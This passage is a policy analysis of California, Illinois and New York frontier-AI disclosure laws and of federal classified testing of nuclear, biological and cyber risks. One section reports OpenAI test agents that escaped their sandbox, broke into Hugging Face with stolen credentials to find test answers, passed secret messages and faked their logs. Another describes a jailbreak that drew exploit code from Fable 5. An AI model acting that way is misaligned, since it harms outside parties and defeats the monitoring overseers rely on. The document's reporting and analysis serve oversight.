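Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, whistleblower reports and the summaries about internal use are all exempt from the state's public-records law. The office's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for confidential submissions but contains no reports, and no individual report appears to be public. Beginning in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the incident reports shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted.

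Illinois also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. It tried to exempt whistleblower reports too, but the exemption cites an unrelated section of the act, probably because of a drafting mistake.

The California attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, the legislature, the governor or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to national security, among other things. Illinois has a similar rule for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services may also transmit incident reports. Neither California nor Illinois lists the internal-use summaries among the documents officials may forward. Both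 states allow access only to staff with "a specific need to know," the same phrase federal agencies use for classified information.

Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing. They think assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that the federal government will usually have to respond to any serious threat the assessments reveal. The restriction reverses the access problem, because a state office could have a warning that it had no clear authority to pass on. The developer could still tell federal agencies itself, and most leading developers already have testing agreements with CAISI.

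California and Illinois also let developers follow federal rules in place of the state's. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated standard satisfies California's incident-reporting rules by complying with it, and violates California law if it fails to comply. Illinois applies this arrangement to its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

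Such a federal standard could reflect classified evidence, like the federal guidance that SB 1047 borrowed, but it would not have to require reports to the state. If California accepted the standard, it could therefore get better-informed rules but lose the reports its own officials would have used to learn what was happening.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages.

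KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other methods to break into its systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

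Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the intrusion under any of the three laws, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as deception. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was probably not "designed to elicit" this behavior, because it tested hacking. It would be hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's exclusion for tests applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit the deception. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

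The deputy director of homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, the AI research nonprofit METR reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Faking logs looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. METR's findings don't settle whether the incident was reportable, because any increase in catastrophic risk would still be in dispute. But they suggest that state officials reached their view without some of the best evidence, which was unclassified and in OpenAI's records.

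If OpenAI had been required to report, the Office of Emergency Services would have received the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and confirmation that it involved internal use of a model. Without any federal intelligence, officials could have learned from this report that OpenAI's containment had failed, that an unreleased model was involved, and that another company had suffered a break-in. The attorney general could then have compared the incident with OpenAI's published framework and asked whether OpenAI had done what it promised.

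Officials might have learned little new from the report, however. Counting from OpenAI's announcement on July 21, a California report would not have been due until August 5. A 72-hour deadline would have been more useful, especially if OpenAI had recognized earlier that its agents were out of control.

Without federal help, state officials would have had difficulty finding out whether foreign intelligence services already knew about the flaw that the agents exploited and were using it against other companies. They would also have had difficulty finding out whether investigators had blamed human hackers for other intrusions that escaped agents had carried out. To judge how much the incident added to the danger from cyberattacks, they would also have needed to compare the agents' skill with that of foreign government hackers. The answers affect how worried the state should be and whom it should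 warn. A state office could forward the report to a federal agency and ask, but the agency would have no duty to reply.

But most of what officials would have wanted to know was company information. Arnold and Llerena list many such questions, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. None of the three laws requires incident reports to include the answers. Arnold and Llerena therefore want officials to have the power to write more detailed reporting rules and investigate serious incidents.

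Voluntary disclosure left some questions open. OpenAI gave the outside investigators access to material from only 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated the incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation.

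In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Two years earlier, the company had opposed SB 1047.

### Why the thresholds were so high

Disclosure laws still require legislators to set some thresholds. California's legislature had to decide how much computing power and revenue would bring a company under SB 53, and how much harm would bring an incident under it. The public record shows where some of these numbers came from. In a hearing transcript that CalMatters published, Wiener told legislators that the computing threshold was consistent with the one in SB 1047. The committee analysis lists changes that the legislature made "to address opposition concerns." These raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million,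 and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Another of these changes limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. This is probably why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which a broader category for loss of control might well have included. The legislature narrowed the definition to meet objections. Classified evidence might have strengthened the case for the wider definition, but legislators had written that definition without such evidence.

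Legislators might also have chosen the narrower definition because they underestimated how quickly models' capabilities would improve. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. Legislators could have reduced this error by asking developers about their unreleased models.

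By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must consider scientific literature, national and international standards, federal thresholds, and the views of industry and academics, all of which are normally open sources. The review does not have to cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident," so it does not have to consider the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. The legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change what counts as a reportable incident, although Newsom's office defended the law to Mission Local by saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

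### Bare frameworks and small state offices

A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers all ten subjects but says very little about any of them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, cites xAI's framework as an example, calling it "barebones," with only a cursory and general account of how the company reduces risks. He says California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors usually do.

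The law gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, so promising specific tests and safeguards carries more legal risk than promising to take suitable precautions. Publication creates some pressure to be specific, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare xAI's framework with Anthropic's, but a company willing to look careless can resist that pressure.

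This seriously limits the argument from disclosure. If the developer is responsible for calibration and writes a plan with no clear thresholds, no calibration takes place. State officials could see that such a plan was thin without classified intelligence, but they would need legal power to demand a better one. Even a California official with full security clearance could not use SB 53 to require xAI to add detail.

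New York may be able to do more, because its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act. Bullock thinks these rules could in theory strengthen the transparency requirements. But he doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a New York financial regulator could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the US Department of Commerce could.

Illinois's audits do not solve the problem either, because an auditor can honestly report that a company has complied if it has followed a bare framework. The act requires auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but Bullock notes that it gives no state agency explicit power to make those requirements more specific. Since the developer chooses and pays the auditor, he expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. The act forbids a developer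 to make payment depend on the audit's results, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year.

Bullock attributes these weaknesses to the limited capacity of state governments. He thinks the federal government has far more expertise and money for complex regulation, and that its agencies have decades of practice writing technical rules. He supports a federal framework that would include stronger versions of the duties in the state laws, although he has doubts about how seriously the Commerce Department would take the job. His argument is closer to the one OpenAI made in 2024 than to the access argument.

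A shortage of staff and a lack of intelligence can both make it harder for an office to decide which reports are urgent. Suppose a company reports that a model tried to evade its monitoring and send files to an outside server. An analyst who knew that a foreign intelligence service used that server would be alarmed, but a state official without that information might treat the report as a minor fault. A larger staff would not help much unless someone on it could see the intelligence.

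The state could reduce this risk by forwarding every incident report to a federal agency unless there was a good reason not to. Its staff would then not have to recognize the dangerous ones themselves. California and Illinois permit this, but neither requires it. Their reporting offices also do homeland security work, which gives some staff a route to security clearances and federal threat information. New York put its new office in a financial regulator, where few officials are likely to have such a route.

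## Nuclear and biological weapons: what is secret and what is published

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for the access argument. When a developer tests its own model for most kinds of danger, the company owns the results, and a state can require it to disclose them. But if the test concerns nuclear weapons, federal law may make the results secret as soon as they exist, so a state official can lack information about what the model can do, as well as about threats. Biological weapons are closer to the usual case, because companies and independent researchers publish much of what they learn about how much models can help someone make one.

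### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear-weapons information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, a rule lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. He used only public information, but the government classified his work.

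It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The US attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law. The government did this in 1979 in *United States v. Progressive*. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and written an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that Morland had revealed "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." The judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later that year after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

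Like Morland, a language model can assemble scattered public facts into something more dangerous. Zhang and Henderson think a developer could well be liable if its model gave instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if they came entirely from public sources. They also note that the *Progressive* judge seemed to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the information itself. A developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would find it harder to plead ignorance. If they are right, nuclear risk assessments published under state disclosure laws could become evidence against developers in a federal case.

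The born-secret doctrine might apply to the model as well as its answers. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights may be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. Both suggestions are analogies from a single preliminary ruling that binds no other court.

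### Why a state cannot check the answers

To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner asks it technical questions and compares its replies with the correct answers. Textbooks contain the answers for basic physics, but the answers to the most important design questions are Restricted Data, which federal officials may share only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. Governors' special access to classified information probably does not cover Restricted Data, because that access comes from an executive order, which cannot override the statute that protects the data.

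A state could hire a retired weapons designer, who would recognize a correct answer but could not tell uncleared colleagues that it was correct. It could also ask a physicist without a clearance to write an answer key from public sources. The physicist could not be sure the key was right, and a correct key might be Restricted Data. Because the crime depends on intent, the physicist would probably not go to prison for writing the key, but the state still could not safely publish it, give it to the developer, or use it in open court.

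The state would also need somewhere to keep the material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, did not authorize its first cloud environment for secret and Restricted Data until 2026, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

A state therefore cannot itself test frontier models for the nuclear knowledge that matters most, or enforce a rule that depends on the result. Its legislators could still decide, as California's did in SB 1047, that mass casualties from a nuclear weapon count as a critical harm.

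### Whether federal law displaces state rules on nuclear information

Zhang and Henderson argue that states may have no authority over nuclear information. Under field preemption, federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, even state law that agrees with it. They say that the Atomic Energy Act has no savings clause preserving state authority, and that Congress wrote the Act's rules on Restricted Data to prevent the same harm that parts of SB 1047 addressed. On this view, a state would lack authority even if its officials had access to all the relevant classified information.

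Zhang and Henderson present this argument as a risk to state laws, but it remains untested on AI. A court might treat a ban on models that reveal nuclear secrets differently from a duty to publish a safety plan, which does not regulate who may communicate nuclear data. The argument also covers only nuclear information, because biological, chemical and cyber risks have no equivalent of Restricted Data. A court could therefore strike down the nuclear part of a state law and leave the rest. Congress could extend the approach, but only by passing new legislation. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

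Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises a nuclear-secrecy question and to tell developers how to test for it. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. They also question whether controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. Controlling later steps in making a weapon might then be better. Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar recommendation in 2024, when they called for federal rules on physical tools.

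### How the NNSA tested Claude

The federal government has the answers that states lack, and it has used them to test a frontier model. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its specialists "red-teamed" the model, meaning they tried to make it reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

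Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email. The list worked rather like a tear line, because it let the NNSA share a usable result without revealing the secrets behind it.

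The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

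If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, these percentages imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of them. In real use, where almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably innocent, that rate could produce many false alarms for every correct one. After deployment, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

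All these numbers describe the filter, not how much the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's account also does not give the results of the NNSA's red-teaming. A state official can learn from it that federal specialists tested Claude and that the company acted on their advice, but not how dangerous Claude was.

This testing was voluntary, and it soon got caught up in politics. In early 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson who said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. CAISI still had a testing agreement with Anthropic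 in mid-2026, so the order does not seem to have ended all federal testing of its models, though CAISI's role had not included nuclear tests.

If a developer refuses to cooperate, the federal government has a legal remedy that states lack. Zhang and Henderson say the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer if they suspect its model discloses sensitive nuclear information.

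### Who ran which tests, and what remains in 2026

The Biden administration's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* divided the testing of frontier models among agencies.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Same, using Restricted Data and threat information |
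| Cyber | AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | National Security Agency |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute to plan them; Energy to set up a pilot project |

The memorandum required the Department of Energy to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it. Evaluators were to test the model as received and, where appropriate, after modifying it to improve its performance. Each year the department was to report its findings and any need for corrective action to the president, including action to prevent the release of Restricted Data. Other agencies were to send their test results to the AI Safety Institute, which would warn the developer if a model could seriously harm public safety. The testing provisions gave states no role and no right to the results.

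A month later the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories also took part. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies, all federal, were participating.

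CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators could assess the models' underlying capabilities. The agreements it signed that month also allowed testing in classified environments.

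In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mostly about getting advanced AI to the military and intelligence agencies faster. Its public text does not assign nuclear or biological tests of commercial models to any agency, though the classified annex it called for within 90 days might. The classified benchmarking process that the White House ordered the same month is for cyber capabilities.

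The Atomic Energy Act is still in force, because a president cannot repeal a statute. CAISI's agreements with developers do not depend on the old memorandum either, and the Commerce Department could presumably keep the TRAINS Taskforce going on its own authority. But the 30-day deadline no longer applies, and the yearly nuclear report to the president is no longer required. A state legislator who wants to require "the federal nuclear test" cannot tell from the new memorandum which agency, if any, must run it.

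### What companies and researchers publish about biology

The methods for growing and handling pathogens come largely from ordinary laboratory science, most of which the government cannot classify, so any competent group of biologists can write a test and an answer key. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that CAISI gets access to private benchmarks through agreements with outside organizations, and lists RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio among its partners. Federal evaluators can use tests written outside the government, which would be hard to arrange for nuclear weapon design.

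The difference shows in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. One Anthropic card covers radiological and nuclear risks in less than a page, but has about eleven pages on the results of ten biology exercises, including long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and red-teaming with CAISI. A later Anthropic card has much the same balance.

Anthropic's cards for 2026 use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with "CB-1" capabilities can help with known kinds of weapons, and one with "CB-2" capabilities can help with new ones. In *Claude Fable 5*, a card that also covers the Mythos 5 model, Anthropic places Mythos 5 in CB-1 but not CB-2, and calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classifies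 Claude Opus 5 the same way and judges its risk to be no higher than that of Mythos 5. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

A state official without a clearance can learn a good deal from these statements. Anthropic has become less confident that its best models fall short of the higher threshold, and the official could reasonably ask what evidence would convince the company that a model had crossed it. The cards' weakness is that Anthropic both sets the thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. An outside biologist could check that judgment if the state could require the company to hand over its test data.

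Independent researchers have also directly tested whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial with 153 participants. On the main measure, 5.2 percent of participants with access to AI models succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that was roughly four people compared with five.

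The trial found no sign that the models helped people reach this goal, but so few participants succeeded that even a doubling of the success rate would have been hard to detect. The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The result does not contradict Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5, which concerned a newer model and attackers with far more skill and money. A larger trial with current models would best help a legislator decide how worried to be, and a university could run one without access to secrets.

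### What stays secret, and what difference it would make

Intelligence agencies keep secret much of what they know about which groups want biological weapons, how far those groups have got, and what foreign governments' weapons programs can do. The 2024 memorandum told the Department of Homeland Security to supply "threat and risk information" to help agencies choose classified biological and chemical tests, interpret the results, and recommend safeguards. If federal evaluators need such intelligence to interpret their own tests, state officials could misread the same results without it.

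Suppose federal agencies knew that several extremist groups had obtained a pathogen but had failed to grow it. A legislature writing a list of required tests would then want to prioritize testing whether models can help grow pathogens. If the main danger were instead a foreign government's weapons program, help for beginners would matter less, because the program would already employ trained scientists. The legislature might reserve its strictest safeguards for models that could help design new weapons. In both cases, secret information would change a rule that set specific capability limits.

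Secret intelligence about biology would make much less difference to a law that required developers to test for both dangers and disclose the results. The law could stay the same, and the intelligence would mainly affect which results officials read first and which companies they questioned. Such intelligence therefore helps more with ranking threats than with deciding what most state rules so far should say.

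Developers usually lack this intelligence too. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers argue that companies have neither the national security expertise nor the commercial incentive to manage these risks, and that the federal government should take on this work. They expect voluntary information-sharing between developers and the government to prove insufficient as developers have more to lose from being open, so they want federal agencies to prepare a plan for compulsory testing. Their proposals are federal, but their criticism applies equally to state laws that let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

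### What a state can require without access

For nuclear risks, a state could require a developer to offer each new frontier model to the federal government for testing and to report whether a test took place. The report could include the agency's name, the model version and, as far as secrecy rules allow, whether the agency asked for changes and whether the developer made them. State officials could ask the agency to confirm these facts without seeing the test questions. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use a federal one.

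The law would have to require developers only to offer their models for testing, because a state cannot make a federal agency run a test. If the law prohibited release until the test was complete, an agency that was slow or in a dispute with the developer could keep the model off the market indefinitely. A time limit would prevent that, and the 30 days in the 2024 memorandum would be an obvious choice. Smaller developers might also need help finding the right federal office. Even then, the state would learn little about how strict the test was from a report that a model had passed.

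A state could also require developers to screen conversations for nuclear misuse and publish the error rates, as Anthropic did voluntarily. Officials could compare companies' figures, but they would have to trust the NNSA's judgment that the test prompts resembled real attempts to build a weapon.

A state could go much further in biology. It could specify which tests developers must run, have its own biologists examine the results, and require an independent laboratory trial for models above a certain capability. The main obstacles would be money, expertise and time, since a developer might release a newer model before the trial finished.

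## Claude Fable 5 and the classified cyber benchmark

In June 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to measure AI models' hacking abilities in secret. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for more than two weeks. Computer scientists outside government can write tests of hacking ability, as biologists can for dangerous biology, so a state could in principle measure this risk itself. But the federal threshold for a dangerous model is secret, so a state cannot use the same one.

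### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find software flaws and exploit them on its own. Anthropic shared it with 50 organizations to help them find and repair such flaws. When the company proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these organizations and the government.

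Anthropic presumably kept the details of unpatched flaws private so that attackers could not use them. State cybersecurity staff would have wanted those details to protect state systems, but legislators deciding how to regulate the model had little use for them.

In late April the White House's cyber office met technology companies and trade groups, and officials considered having the Pentagon test AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have made federal review mandatory, and that a later draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump dropped the 90-day draft in May and signed a less demanding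 order on June 2.

### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

The June order applies to "covered frontier models," a category based on cyber capabilities. State laws mostly use computing power instead, so a model could fall under one set of rules and not the other.

1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. They consult White House officials and NIST.
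2. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects military and intelligence computer systems, decides at what threshold a model counts as covered. The director consults the head of CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
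5. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license. The 30-day maximum runs only until the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The process also does not consider biological capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

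The order is unclear about how much the NSA director decides. Grammatically, the director's "determination" is the choice of threshold, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reads it as the decision on whether a particular model meets the threshold. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), thinks the director has both powers. Liu objects that nobody outside the agency could then catch its mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. This could make the assessments more reliable, but it would not let states see them.

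The order's text expressly classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The voluntary framework, which contains the rules for steps 3 to 5, is unclassified. The White House announced on August 3 that agencies had finished it on time, but declined to publish it. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

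The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft of the framework. The White House planned to give details of the final version only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for related documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

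State officials therefore lack both the threshold and the framework, but restrictions on access explain only why they lack the threshold. They would need a clearance and a need to know to see it. The White House could send the framework to all fifty governors without declassifying anything.

### What the order gives state and local authorities

States appear once in the order, in a provision on defending computer systems. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, had 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools and services. These could include covered frontier models "where appropriate."

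The order therefore treats states as possible users of covered models. A state could use such a model to search its benefits or voter registration systems for flaws before an attacker found them. If CISA offered the state a model and described it as covered, officials would also learn that the model had crossed the federal threshold, but not what the threshold was or how far the model had exceeded it.

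State regulators get nothing comparable. Agencies are to share benchmark assessments with "AI developers and researchers," not with state regulators. A scientist at a state university might count as a researcher, but could not pass classified results to the state's attorney general. The order also gives states no right they could enforce in court.

A separate provision set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. It works with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so a city that runs its own water system might take part as an operator. The city could learn which software to repair, and its state might learn something from the city. This would help both defend their systems, but the state would learn little about which AI models it should regulate.

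### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and made it generally available, but offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the directive contained no specific details of the national security concern and that officials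 had described their evidence only verbally.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of the grounds in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generation and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

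If these tests were sound, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government has not published a rival assessment. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after it improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement is some support from within the Commerce Department itself, though the account of it comes from Anthropic.

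The directive was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from the Commerce Department that a particular company needs a license for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, one of the regulations Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China. Commerce did not explain in the letter which of these uses the models made possible. The essay also casts doubt on whether letting a foreigner send prompts to a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the model's weights or code.

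Members of Congress did not know the government's legal reasoning either. The June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked the department to identify every authority it relied on and say whether it had followed the required interagency and public notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

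Commerce relaxed the controls in two stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports from the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place to prevent the models from being diverted to others. On June 30 he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days and the shutdown about 19.

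By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised federal agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notice of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat intelligence reports. It made no similar offer to the states in that post.

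The evidence known to have prompted the directive was capability information from a private company, Amazon, which could have sent the same report to California's attorney general. To judge how serious it was, the state would have needed engineers who could try the technique on Fable 5 and other models, but they would not have needed clearances. Commerce may also have had secret threat information, for example that a foreign intelligence service was already using the jailbreak. Commerce's reference to military intelligence is compatible with that, but nobody has produced evidence of it. A state without such information could have underestimated the danger.

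### Surprise and speed

Bullock writes that in June the government was "apparently caught by surprise" and "had to scramble" to respond, using legal powers not designed for AI. He considers this a serious problem even if the decision itself was justified. His remark is an inference from the government's behavior and refers to the June 12 decision, not the Mythos announcement in April.

Much of the record supports him. Commerce acted three days after the launch and gave Anthropic no detailed explanation, although the agencies had had plenty of opportunity to prepare. Anthropic says it had worked closely with the government, including national security agencies, for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, and that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If federal officials had thought the model too dangerous to release, they could have said so then.

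But they may have understood the model's capabilities and been surprised only by one jailbreak. No tester can expect to find every jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Intelligence about foreign hackers would not have helped much in predicting which prompts a team at Amazon would try. The agencies that tested the safeguards might also have disagreed with Commerce about the risk, or not known what the department was planning. Any of these explanations could be true even if the government had the classified information.

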